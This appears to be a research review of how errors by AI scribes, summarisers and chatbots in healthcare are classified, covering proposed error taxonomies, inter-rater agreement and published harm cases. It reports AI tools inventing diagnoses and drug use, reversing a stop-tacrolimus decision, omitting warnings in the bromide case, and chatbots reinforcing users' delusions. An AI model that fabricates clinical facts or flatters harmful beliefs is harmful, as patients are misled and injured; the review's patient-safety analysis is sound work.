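The eighteen devices with reports coded "insufficient information" seemed to have about three times the risk of recall, though the 95% credible interval (0.90 to 12.87) included no difference. If the association is real, some of the vaguest reports concern products with serious faults.

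*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also found that few devices had any reports. It covered clearances from 1995 to July 2023 and found reported adverse events for 5.2% of the devices, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI.

These studies provide little evidence about language models, because most of the devices analyse images or signals such as heart rhythms. Imaging devices accounted for 81% of the reports in the Australian study, and 692 of the 903 devices in Ren and colleagues' study were for radiology. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that measuring features of images was still the most common use, although its share had recently fallen.

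IMDRF has codes for the two main errors an X-ray program can make when looking for pneumonia: missing it and reporting it when it isn't there. But a clinical note written by a language model can be wrong in any sentence, and "Incorrect result" could cover an invented embolism, a missing allergy or a treatment meant for someone else. An analyst would have to read the narrative to find out which.

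## What new classifications of AI error have been proposed, and how reliable are they?

Since 2025, several research teams have published codes for errors in AI-written text that are more specific than "incorrect result". Most codes describe what is wrong with the text, so a coder can distinguish an invented embolism from a missing allergy. The teams developed the codes on AI output they could compare with its source, or on test cases they wrote themselves. No published test appears to have used real incident reports, which may come from people who saw only a wrong prescription or an unnecessary scan.

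### Input errors and output errors

The scheme closest to ordinary patient safety work comes from MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington, DC area. *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI* (Hose, Handley and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into those in the AI system's input and those in its output, with specific types for each. The four output types are omission, addition, wrong output, and irrelevant or misplaced text. In the prednisolone case, a dose that nobody stated would be an addition, while a spoken 15 mg that became 50 mg would be a wrong output.

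Hose and colleagues tried the scheme on two kinds of software. They found 45 errors in language models' answers to 27 medical questions from patients, and 66 errors in an ambient scribe's notes on 11 simulated visits. Omissions made up 42% of the errors in the answers and 83% of those in the notes. The team rated a quarter of the errors in the answers as highly clinically significant, but none of those in the notes. The samples were small, so this is little evidence that scribes are safer than chatbots.

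These results concern output errors, so they don't measure how well the input half of the scheme works. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* suggests that the input half could be useful. In simulated consultations with 20 interpreter errors, one scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and another carried 12. The scribes repeated eight and ten, respectively, of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, but only three and two of the ten in interpreting the clinician's, presumably because they could often use the clinician's original words. A note that repeats an interpreter's mistake is faithful to what the scribe heard, so the remedy is better interpreting rather than a better model.

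The output types have been used more. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) studied two commercial AI scribes in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. According to *One note in three*, reviewers sorted 127 errors into the four types, and omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

*One note in three* also sorted its own 618 findings this way. Wrong output accounted for 33.5%, additions for 29.3%, omissions for 23.1% and irrelevant or misplaced text for 7.4%. An automatic matcher couldn't place the remaining 6.6% because their descriptions contained none of the words it looked for. When the researchers grouped the findings by similarity instead, they got 17 clusters, and only one didn't fit the published schemes. It contained the treatment that a clinician took back aloud but two scribes recorded as given, which could arguably count as wrong output.

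The four types cover nearly every error because they are so broad. "Wrong output" included both an ECG recorded as done when the clinic still had to arrange it and a grandmother's cancer recorded as the mother's. *One note in three* therefore added a second level of 13 categories, including timing, negation and attribution to the wrong person.

More detailed labels can also be misleading. The largest cluster had "omissions" in its name, but 20 of its 111 findings came from a search for fabrications. In one, a patient with chest pain answered inaudibly when asked about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

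### A grid for severity

Asgari and colleagues sorted hallucinations into fabrications, negations, causality errors and contextual errors. A causality error supplies a cause that nobody stated, and a contextual error mixes up unrelated topics. They sorted omissions by whether the missing facts concerned the current problem, the patient's background (including medicines and allergies), or the explanation and plan.

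Some errors could fit more than one category. If a note attributes a cough to smoking but nobody in the consultation made that connection, one reviewer might classify the error as causality and another as fabrication.

Marking errors as major or minor is only the first step in grading severity. The team then places major errors on a grid, as makers of medical devices do, with five levels of likelihood on one side and five levels of harm on the other. In simplified form, and leaving out psychological harm, the levels of harm are:

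| Level | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury, quick recovery | |
| Significant | Minor injury, slow recovery | Minor injury, quick recovery |
| Considerable | Severe injury, quick recovery | Minor injury, slow recovery |
| Major | Death or permanent incapacity | Severe injury, quick recovery |
| Catastrophic | | Death or permanent incapacity |

Any harm to several patients ranks one level above the same harm to one patient. This extra level, which NCC MERP's index lacks, suits software that can repeat a mistake across many hospitals. The word "major" is easy to misread, though, because a major error is one that could change a patient's care, while a major harm can be a death.

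The grid's likelihood scale works less well. Errors in fewer than 1% of notes count as "very low" likelihood, which the grid describes as a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. But an error that a scribe makes in 0.5% of notes will appear in 5,000 of every million notes. Each experiment also had only 25 notes, so a single error gives a rate of 4%. If reviewers found no errors of a given type in 25 notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%.

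Another team, at a Japanese hospital, has used the scheme. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reported 19 hallucinations, of which 12 were contextual, six were fabrications and none were negations. Five of the six fabrications were major. In Asgari and colleagues' study, 30% of hallucinations were negations and only 17% were contextual. Differences in software and documents may explain the contrast, but the two groups of reviewers may also have distinguished "mixed up" from "made up" differently.

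### Would anyone notice the error?

Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA) is an engineering method for finding weaknesses before they cause an accident. Analysts list the ways a process could fail and score each one for how often it happens, how bad its effects would be, and how hard it would be to detect. In many versions they then multiply the three scores.

For example, the scribe that turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark about having no fun made an error that any doctor would spot. On scales where 5 is worst, it might score 2 for occurrence, 3 for severity and 1 for detectability, and multiplying these gives 6. If the scribe had written the name of a different heart drug, the first two scores might be the same but detectability could be 5, which gives 30.

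Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted the method to AI-written summaries. Eight experts from different fields drew up a list of failure modes from published studies and their own discussions, and the final version has 14. Reviewers used it on 36 discharge summaries that gpt-oss-120b had written from the records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. They found it fairly easy to use, with an average score of 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted usability questionnaire. Four patients is a small sample, since summaries of the same patient are likely to share many difficulties.

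The detectability score is valuable because some errors are much easier to miss than others. It is hard to estimate from incident reports, though, because they include only errors that somebody detected. Estimating the occurrence score from reports also requires knowing how many summaries the tool wrote. FMECA is therefore better suited to testing a product before a hospital buys it. The hospital could later check whether the errors it had scored as hard to detect were missing from its reports, which might mean that staff weren't noticing them.

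### Messages, discharge documents and safety limits

Stanford researchers produced the most detailed of these schemes, which classifies errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, began with 37 codes that physicians and researchers had brainstormed. A language model then applied these codes to 1,000 real cases, each containing a patient's message, the AI draft and the reply the clinician sent, and proposed 13 more codes. A physician reviewed the results, and the team removed duplicates, split codes that were too broad and coded another 100 messages by hand.

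The final version has 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, accessibility, and bias and stigmatisation. Some codes, such as "lack of empathy" and "message too short", would help a developer improve the drafts but would rarely be a reason to file an incident report. The domains divide the errors unevenly. When a physician checked 100 drafts, 57 had at least one error, and 54 of those had an error in clinical reasoning, so a hospital that counted errors by domain would learn little it couldn't have guessed.

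Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, describe a study at a hospital in Brescia, Italy, in which an AI system writes a plain-language document for patients going home. The system works from the hospital's discharge report and a recording of the discharge conversation. The physician who checks the document can record errors in seven categories: factual errors, omissions, hallucinations, linguistic issues, contradictions with the source, presentation errors and formatting errors. Follow-up questions cover the subtype and severity.

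Three of these categories overlap. If the discharge report lists a penicillin allergy and the AI document lists none, the physician could reasonably choose factual error, hallucination or contradiction. Unlike most of the other schemes, the protocol also records the human response. The physician marks each document as suitable, suitable with minor corrections or unsuitable, and the patient never receives an unsuitable one. The team began collecting data on 29 May 2026 and plans to enrol 200 patients. The treating physician does the checking, so the study can't measure how often physicians agree unless a second physician checks the same documents.

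*MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026), written by a hospital doctor in Istanbul, classifies errors by which safety limit, or "safety gate", the AI crossed. The six gates are missed urgent escalation, unsafe remote dosing, unsafe discharge reassurance, evidence fabrication or overclaim, unsafe protocol execution, and a source support gap. A severity score runs from 1 for awkward wording to 5 for an unsafe action or false reassurance.

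This approach works better for errors in replies where every sentence is true. The reply that offers antacids to a patient with signs of a heart attack contains no addition or wrong output. A coder could call the missing warning an omission, but "missed urgent escalation" describes the danger much better.

The evidence for the scheme is thin so far. Ozkan wrote 44 fictional cases and reviewed them alone. Sixteen are classified as missed urgent escalation, four have no gate yet, and 37 are rated 4 or 5 for severity. These counts reflect which cases Ozkan chose to write, not how often models make such errors.

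### Which additions count as fabrication?

The schemes differ most in what they would call a fabrication.

| Scheme | What counts as fabrication | Severity | Cause | Human response | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hose and colleagues | An addition to the output | Low, moderate or high | Partly, through the input stage | No | Chatbot answers and simulated visits |
| Asgari and colleagues | Information the source doesn't contain | Major or minor, then a grid | No | No | Notes on mock consultations |
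| Bednarczyk and colleagues | Depends on which of 14 failure modes applies | Five-point scale | No | Partly, through detectability | Summaries of four real patients |
| Chen and colleagues | No separate domain; clinical reasoning is closest | No | No | No | Real drafts to patients |
| Pelizzari and colleagues | Hallucination, separate from factual error and contradiction | Yes | No | Accepted, corrected or withheld | Real discharge documents, in progress |
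| Ozkan | Invented or overstated evidence | 1 to 5 | No | No | Fictional cases |

Ozkan's category covers claims about evidence, such as an invented study, so the false embolism wouldn't fit it well. Other definitions are much wider. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review, lists "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination, although Asgari and colleagues classify omissions separately. The definition in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* includes unsafe recommendations and failure to follow instructions. Leaving out an allergy could therefore raise the hallucination rate in one study but not in another.

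A strict definition of error, which counts anything absent from the source, is awkward because some additions are useful. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026) had a model explain cancer specialists' recommendations to patients. The specialists' document doesn't define a biomarker because its readers know what one is, but a patient needs the definition. Pakull and colleagues recorded whether each error concerned the specialists' document or general medical knowledge. Under their scheme, an added definition is an error only if it is wrong, and it is then classed as a factual error about general knowledge. Seven oncologists used the scheme on 50 documents and found errors in 16% of 1,420 paragraphs.

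Reasonable inferences are also hard to classify. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, a study of rehabilitation reports, counted them separately as "deductions". It classed 9.0% of 1,190 phrases as hallucinations and 19.7% as deductions. Counting deductions as hallucinations would have raised the hallucination rate to 28.7%.

Defining fabrication as something "no source supports" works only if everyone knows which sources count. For a scribe's note, the sources might be the recording alone, or the recording and the patient's record. For an explanation written for patients, they must include accepted medical knowledge.

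### Do two people choose the same code?

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which two people who classify the same event choose the same category. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can look good even when a scheme works badly, because people sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

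Suppose two reviewers each sort the same 100 errors into omissions and fabrications, with these results:

| | Second reviewer: omission | Second reviewer: fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: omission | 70 | 10 |
| First reviewer: fabrication | 10 | 10 |

The two reviewers agree on 80 of the 100 errors. But each called 80% of the errors omissions and 20% fabrications. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "omission" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and "fabrication" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Under one common convention, this is "fair" agreement, with "moderate" starting above 0.40 and "substantial" above 0.60.

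The low kappa reflects a real problem in the example. At least one reviewer chose fabrication for 30 of the errors, but they agreed on only ten of those. A hospital that wanted to find every fabrication would get a different list from each reviewer. This matters for scribes because most of their errors can be omissions. Hose and colleagues found that 83% were, and two people who assigned the omission label at random but at that rate would agree at least 69% of the time.

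Few of the teams have published agreement figures for their codes. Bednarczyk and colleagues report moderate to substantial agreement on failure modes and good agreement on severity and detectability. If they used the common labels, "moderate to substantial" means a kappa between 0.41 and 0.80. Agreement improved between the first and second rounds of coding, so the reviewers probably needed practice, which a nurse who reports one AI error a year won't get.

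Asgari and colleagues did not report how often the two doctors who checked each note disagreed. Two of the study's authors, both employees of the company that makes the product, scored the harm. Ozkan has not measured agreement but plans to add a second reviewer.

Related studies give a mixed picture:

| Source | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* | Whether a scribe had repeated a known error | 97.5% (39 of 40) |
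| *One note in three* | How severe an omitted fact was, against a written rubric | 70% exact, the rest within one grade |
| *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* | Errors in rewritten psychiatric notes, three raters | Krippendorff's alpha 0.64 |
| *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* | Overall quality of reports, two raters | Weighted kappa 0.354 |

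Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and works with more than two raters. Researchers often want at least 0.67, so the psychiatric study fell just short. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a graded scale. The 0.354 figure is for quality ratings, not error codes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 0.53.

The interpreter study had the highest reliability because its task was easy: the researchers knew what each interpreter error was and only had to look for it in the note. The scribes repeated 23 of the 40 possible errors, so chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.95. Kenaston and colleagues' rubric for cancer notes, which also relies on visible features of the text, was nearly as reliable. Clear definitions may affect reliability more than the number of categories does.

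Reviewers also have to agree that an error exists before they can agree on its type. *One note in three* measured how much that first judgment depends on the instructions. A model reviewed the same 1,295 possible errors twice, with the same evidence and settings, and confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one.

People may be lenient even without being told to be. A physician on the research team, who didn't know which findings had passed the strict review, judged 20 of the 21 that passed and all nine that were rejected to be genuine errors. In another sample, an independent clinician judged all 12 accepted findings and all four rejected ones to be genuine. According to the paper, this could mean that nearly all the findings were real, or that clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

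Software can't yet replace the second reviewer in Chen and colleagues' scheme. They compared a language model's error codes with one physician's on 100 drafts. The model chose exactly the same codes for 33 drafts, or for 50 when it could also see how clinicians had answered similar messages. The physician found no errors in 43 drafts, so a program that never reported an error would have matched the physician on those 43, more than the model did without those answers and only slightly fewer than it did with them. The model did find many real errors. Nobody knows how often a second physician would have matched the first.

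High agreement wouldn't prove that a code is right, either. Two reviewers might both attribute the false embolism to the doctor's carelessness every time, with a kappa of 1, and still lead the hospital to choose the wrong remedy.

### A flag, a new taxonomy, or neither?

The least disruptive option is to keep the existing taxonomies and add a flag for events involving AI. Imperial College London's *Embedding AI Error Detection Into Primary Care Safety Culture* argues that general practices should handle AI errors with the audit, governance and incident reporting they already use for human error, which supports the general approach but not a flag in particular. A wrong dose would still be classified as a medication error, so a hospital could still compare wrong doses from year to year. The flag would also be quick to fill in and would require no knowledge of language models.

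A flag for AI involvement works only if the reporter knows, or at least suspects, that AI played a part. MedStar has added a way to report AI problems, and Duke Health is introducing a flag. But Raj Ratwani, who directs MedStar's human factors centre and helped develop the Hose scheme, called MedStar's version "a weak solution". In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), he explains that staff may notice a problem but attribute it to something else. A flag also does not distinguish an invented embolism from a missing allergy.

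A separate AI taxonomy would sort these reports by type of error. It could distinguish a misheard dose from an invented one, and developers could see whether an update had reduced fabrications but increased omissions. However, it would not help reporters who don't know that AI was involved, and they would be even less likely to open a separate AI form than to tick a box on the usual one.

Comparisons between AI and people, like the one in the study of poisoning records, would also become harder. It isn't clear which taxonomy a hospital should adopt, because the Stanford codes are for messages, the Geneva failure modes are for summaries and the Brescia categories are for discharge documents, and a single hospital may use AI for all three.

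Jabin is more sceptical of classification itself. Jabin argues that any set of categories separates people from the software they use, reduces a long process to one moment, treats a fault that spreads as a series of separate incidents, and makes "use error" seem a natural explanation. Jabin still wants hospitals to use classification, but to read the codes alongside narratives and investigations.

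For example, the codes "output error, addition, high significance" would describe the false embolism accurately, but they would leave out why the doctor had no time to check the summary and whether the hospital had encouraged staff to rely on it. If ten hospitals reported similar cases, each would have its own record, and nothing would show that the same software update had caused them all.

That last problem is easier to reduce than Jabin acknowledges. If every record included the product's name and version, an analyst could find the ten cases with a simple search. Jabin accepts that linking related events helps but maintains that the basic limit remains. That limit matters more for explaining the fault than for finding the cases.

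Jabin's argument applies to both a flag and a taxonomy, so it doesn't settle the choice between them. That choice depends largely on who does the coding. A reporter could tick the flag and leave the type of error to a reviewer with access to the recording, as with the follow-up question suggested for medication errors. Hose and colleagues' four output types would suit that reviewer, since they were broad enough to cover nearly all the findings in *One note in three*. The more detailed codes would suit specialists investigating a particular product, who have time to learn the codes and can ask the maker for the necessary information.

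The flag and the four types could also be entered in the same record as the ordinary event type. The prednisolone case would then be recorded as a medication error with an improper dose, flagged as involving AI, and classified as an addition to the note.

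## What do published cases of harm show when they are classified?

The false embolism and the 50 mg of prednisolone are constructed examples, so a coder can know everything about them. Published cases have gaps, and the missing fact is often the one a coder needs to choose between two codes. Some cases describe the patient's illness in detail but not the AI's answer. Others quote the AI's text but do not make clear whether it harmed anyone.

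### Bromide in place of salt

A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first didn't mention taking any medicines or supplements. His blood chloride was 126 mmol/L, well above the normal range of 98 to 108. Within a day he was seeing and hearing things that weren't there and had tried to escape, so doctors held him involuntarily.

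*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, reports that the man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common ingredient of over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety, and too much of it can cause psychosis. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still well, without medication, two weeks after he went home.

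His doctors never saw the conversation, but they worked out from the dates that he had probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, although the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

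That test shows that the model could give such an answer, but not that the man received it. Nobody knows whether he told ChatGPT that he meant to eat the substitute. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* (2025), a spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's terms of service.

### Double vision after a heart procedure

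A transient ischaemic attack (TIA) is a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain. The symptoms pass, but a stroke may follow, so the patient needs urgent assessment. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who had spells of double vision in the days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who did the procedure called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner (GP) or go to an emergency department if they came back.

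When the symptoms came back, the man was already wondering about a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether visual disturbance was possible after catheter ablation, the type of procedure he had had. It said yes and suggested medication, changes in blood pressure and nerve stimulation as causes. It advised him to tell his doctor and added that the problem soon goes away in most cases, and he stayed at home.

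About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Doctors found numbness and clumsiness in his left hand, but scans showed no sign of a stroke, and the symptoms cleared within an hour of his arrival at the stroke unit. He went home after two days with different medication and no lasting deficits.

The paper's title attributes the delay to ChatGPT, which goes further than the facts support. A doctor had already told the man that the symptoms were harmless but that he should seek care if they returned. ChatGPT had told him to inform his doctor, but he did neither. It is also unclear what harm, if any, the delay caused, since he recovered fully.

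The researchers' own test is better evidence against the chatbot. When they changed the question to ask directly whether the visual disturbances could be a stroke, ChatGPT told them not to delay seeking care. The man had left his main worry out of his question, and ChatGPT didn't ask about it, though a nurse on a telephone advice line probably would have.

### An invitation to diabetic screening

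In 2025 a healthy man in his twenties in London received a letter inviting him to a diabetic eye screening appointment, though he didn't have diabetes. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis and looked at his notes with him.

The diagnosis came from a summary labelled as the work of Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health that helps GP practices process incoming documents. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) reviewed the records. The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time of the entry. The summary didn't mention tonsillitis but described chest pain and breathlessness, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, and listed several drugs with their doses. It named the hospital as "Health Hospital" and gave its address as 456 Care Road, Health City.

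Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, told Nolan that a member of staff had noticed the mistake and started to correct the summary, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble called this a "one-off case of human error". The false entry presumably led to the screening invitation. The patient worried briefly, and the nurse's question stopped the error from going further. A doctor who relied on the same record in an emergency might have treated him for heart disease.

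Anima Health didn't answer Nolan's questions, so the software version and the document that Annie received remain unknown. The address looks like placeholder text. If Annie received a sample letter, it may have summarised it accurately, in which case the fix would be to change how documents reach the tool. If Annie received the real letter about tonsillitis, the model invented almost everything, and the fix would be to change the model or its instructions.

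### Cases from 2026

The 2026 cases include several from hospitals and several involving ambient scribes, but the published accounts are shorter. In one, an MRI scan found "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the protective coating of the patient's nerves. The scribe's summary recorded demyelination, which can be a sign of multiple sclerosis. According to the Guardian's *Doctors' AI scribes get names of drugs and diagnoses wrong* (2026), the hospital corrected the entry only after the patient, who works in the NHS, queried it. Healthwatch, the official body that represents patients in England, quotes a patient with a matching account in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). That patient called the experience "very traumatising" and said staff had described the error as a typo.

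The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes two more errors that patients reported to Healthwatch. One scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that has a similar name. Another left out a consultant's instruction that the patient get a repeat prescription for migraine medicine. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that a woman who agreed to AI transcription later found a false statement about drug use in a medical letter.

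The clearest account from a doctor comes from Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist in San Francisco. A patient had serious side effects from tacrolimus, which suppresses the immune system, and they decided to stop it, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". *AI and the Clinical Note* (Yazdany, 2026), a set of slides for a National Academies workshop, doesn't give the outcome. The patient may have taken more of the drug, or Yazdany may have corrected the draft within a minute.

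Two reports in medical journals concern psychosis. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from the man's chatbot conversations, while the doctors in the bromide case had none from their patient's.

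England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is examining how ambient scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to harm in adult hospital care. Its report may provide fuller accounts of hospital cases and is expected in summer 2027, according to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*.

### The cases under four schemes

The table below codes these cases by diagnostic stage (DEER), the medication harm index (NCC MERP), device problem codes (IMDRF) and the generative AI error types proposed by Hose and colleagues. "Or" appears where two careful coders could choose different codes.

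| Case | DEER stage | NCC MERP category | IMDRF problem | Hose error type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | None | F, if bromide counts as a medication | Incorrect result or use problem | Wrong output or omission |
| Delayed TIA diagnosis | Access to care or assessment | Not a medication error | Incorrect result or use problem | Omission or input error |
| Diabetic screening | History | A or B, for the false drug list | Incorrect result | Addition, wrong output or input error |
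| Demyelination | Tests or history | Not a medication error | Incorrect result or false positive | Omission or wrong output |
| Similar drug name | None | Depends on whether the patient received the wrong drug | Incorrect result | Wrong output |
| Missing migraine instruction | None | C or higher, if read literally | Incorrect result | Omission |
| Tacrolimus | None | B if someone caught it, otherwise C or higher | Incorrect result | Wrong output |
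| Psychedelic mushrooms | History | Not a medication error | Incorrect result | Addition |
| Two cases of psychosis | None clear | Not a medication error | Incorrect result or use problem | Wrong output is the closest |

The bromide case is one of the most serious in the table and among the hardest to code. Nobody missed a diagnosis, so the diagnostic scheme doesn't fit. The man was using bromide as food, so the medication scheme fits only if the coder counts bromide as a medication because it used to be one. The coder could then choose F, for temporary harm that led to a hospital admission.

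The error type depends on the man's conversation with ChatGPT, which is missing. If he asked about his diet and ChatGPT suggested bromide, the output was wrong. If he asked a general chemistry question, the answer may have been true, and the error was the lack of a warning. "Incorrect result" would better describe the hospital's chloride test, which misreads high levels of bromide as chloride.

For the TIA, one coder might choose "access to care" because the patient arrived late, and another might choose "assessment" because a doctor had called double vision harmless. Both choices would be reasonable, but neither would show that a chatbot was involved. The "input error" label in the last column treats the patient's incomplete question as the fault. That could help a developer who wants the model to ask more questions, but it comes close to blaming the patient.

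How the screening case is classified depends heavily on who codes it. Noble's phrase "human error" accurately describes the moment when someone saved the wrong version, but that code alone would group the case with misfiled letters. An NHS worker who spoke to Nolan thought such slips fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The record therefore needs codes for both the human error and the device's error. Device codes clearly apply here because Annie is registered with the MHRA as a low-risk medical device, whereas ChatGPT is a general product that patients used for health questions.

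In the demyelination case, the scribe dropped the word "null". Coders will classify this as an omission if they focus on the missing word, or as a wrong output if they focus on the summary's changed meaning. Asgari and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem because it has a category for negations. A hospital using the Hose types could get the same consistency with a written rule, such as counting a missing word as a wrong output whenever its loss reverses the meaning.

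None of the four schemes fits the psychosis cases well. A chatbot that agrees with a delusion has given a wrong answer in some sense, but the harm may build up over many replies that are not alarming individually. To classify such a case, a coder would need the whole conversation and some knowledge of psychiatry.

### What one case can establish

A case report can prove that a kind of error is possible in real use. The screening case shows that an invented diagnosis can get past a human check and into a patient's record. A case can also expose a gap in a reporting form, as the bromide case does for two of the schemes above.

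Proving that AI caused the harm is harder because each step in the argument needs its own evidence. In the bromide case, the blood level and the recovery leave little doubt that bromide made the man ill, but the evidence for ChatGPT's role depends on his memory, and he might have found the same idea on a website. In the TIA case, at least excerpts of the exchange survive, but the harm from the delay is uncertain. Shah and Morrin could read what the chatbot wrote, but their patient had also taken substances that can cause psychosis on their own. Pierre and colleagues note that it is still unclear how often chatbots bring on a new psychosis and how often they worsen an existing one.

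The rate of AI errors can't be calculated from published cases. A case is published only if someone notices the error, connects it to AI and thinks it worth publishing, and nobody counts the conversations or notes in which nothing went wrong. One published poisoning could follow from a single dangerous answer or from one of thousands, the rest of which people ignored.

The published cases are also unrepresentative. A medical journal published the bromide poisoning case partly because the condition had become so rare. All four journal reports described here concern chatbots that patients used themselves, while the hospital cases come from news reports, a patient organization and a set of slides. A hospital that based its categories on these cases would prepare mainly for events that happen outside the hospital.

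The errors in medical records that became public were easy for somebody to recognise. The man in London knew that he didn't have diabetes, and the woman in Gefen's report knew that she hadn't taken mushrooms. A patient is much less likely to notice that a follow-up scan has disappeared from the plan. Healthwatch collected its 44 stories through a voluntary survey, and not all of them were complaints. One patient found that a clinic letter was more accurate than some earlier ones. Healthwatch concludes that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes.

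The two best-known chatbot cases also involve old models. ChatGPT 3.5 dates from 2022, and OpenAI has replaced it several times. If a current model answered the same questions well, that would only show that this particular danger had become less likely.

### Quieter errors in ordinary notes

Studies of routine notes have found different results. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed comments that doctors in a large US hospital system sent through a scribe's app between June 2024 and October 2025. The scribe covered 50,123 outpatient visits, and doctors commented on 467 of them. The researchers removed 77 comments unrelated to safety and used software to group the other 390 by topic.

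| Topic of the comments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug names, doses or instructions | 72 | 18.5% |
| Missing details in sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% |
| Wording, names and pronouns | 61 | 15.6% |
| Missing parts of discussions, such as the risks of surgery | 59 | 15.1% |
| Statements or history attributed to the wrong person | 37 | 9.5% |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% |
| Problems in the history, assessment or plan (two groups) | 60 | 15.4% |

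A typical complaint was that the scribe's instructions for gradually reducing a drug weren't detailed enough. An error like that is unlikely to be reported in the news, but a patient who stops a steroid too quickly can become seriously ill. Some other topics, such as formatting, are only loosely related to safety.

These figures don't give an error rate either. Of the 470 doctors, 415 sent no comments, and one sent 151. The sleep medicine comments seem to come largely from a single specialist. Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor may correct a mistake without reporting it. But they found that the scribe sometimes invented conditions, so the dramatic errors in the published cases also occur in routine use.

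Doctors sent the comments at the point of care, and many of the errors were probably near misses that they corrected before anyone else read the note. In the published screening and demyelination cases, however, the staff missed the false text. Doctors' comments are therefore a poor source of information about the errors that doctors overlook, which are the most likely to reach a patient.

Published cases also differ from tests in their mix of error types. Six of the cases in the table involve a false or incomplete medical record, and only one, the missing migraine instruction, is clearly an omission. Most of the scribe errors in Hose and colleagues' tests were omissions. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* describes simple tests of scribes from 20 approved suppliers, using simulated conversations. Seventeen missed key details about mental health, 12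 recorded something incorrectly and nine invented information. These are counts of suppliers, so they don't show how often each scribe made each kind of error, but like Hose and colleagues' results, they suggest that published cases under-represent omissions.

Simulated visits also avoid the main weakness of the bromide case, because the testers know exactly what everyone said. In *One note in three*, the clinician changed the treatment from a rigid thumb splint to a wrist brace a moment later, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). A coder can confidently classify a note that records the splint as applied, but there was no patient and so no harm to grade.

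At the workshop where Yazdany spoke, Jodyn Platt of the University of Michigan showed an AI-written note about a patient who had no pain when lifting her leg. The note then listed dozens of vehicles that she could get on and off without pain, including a surfboard, a yacht and a maglev train. A doctor would be far more likely to miss an error like "Continue tacrolimus" than this list.

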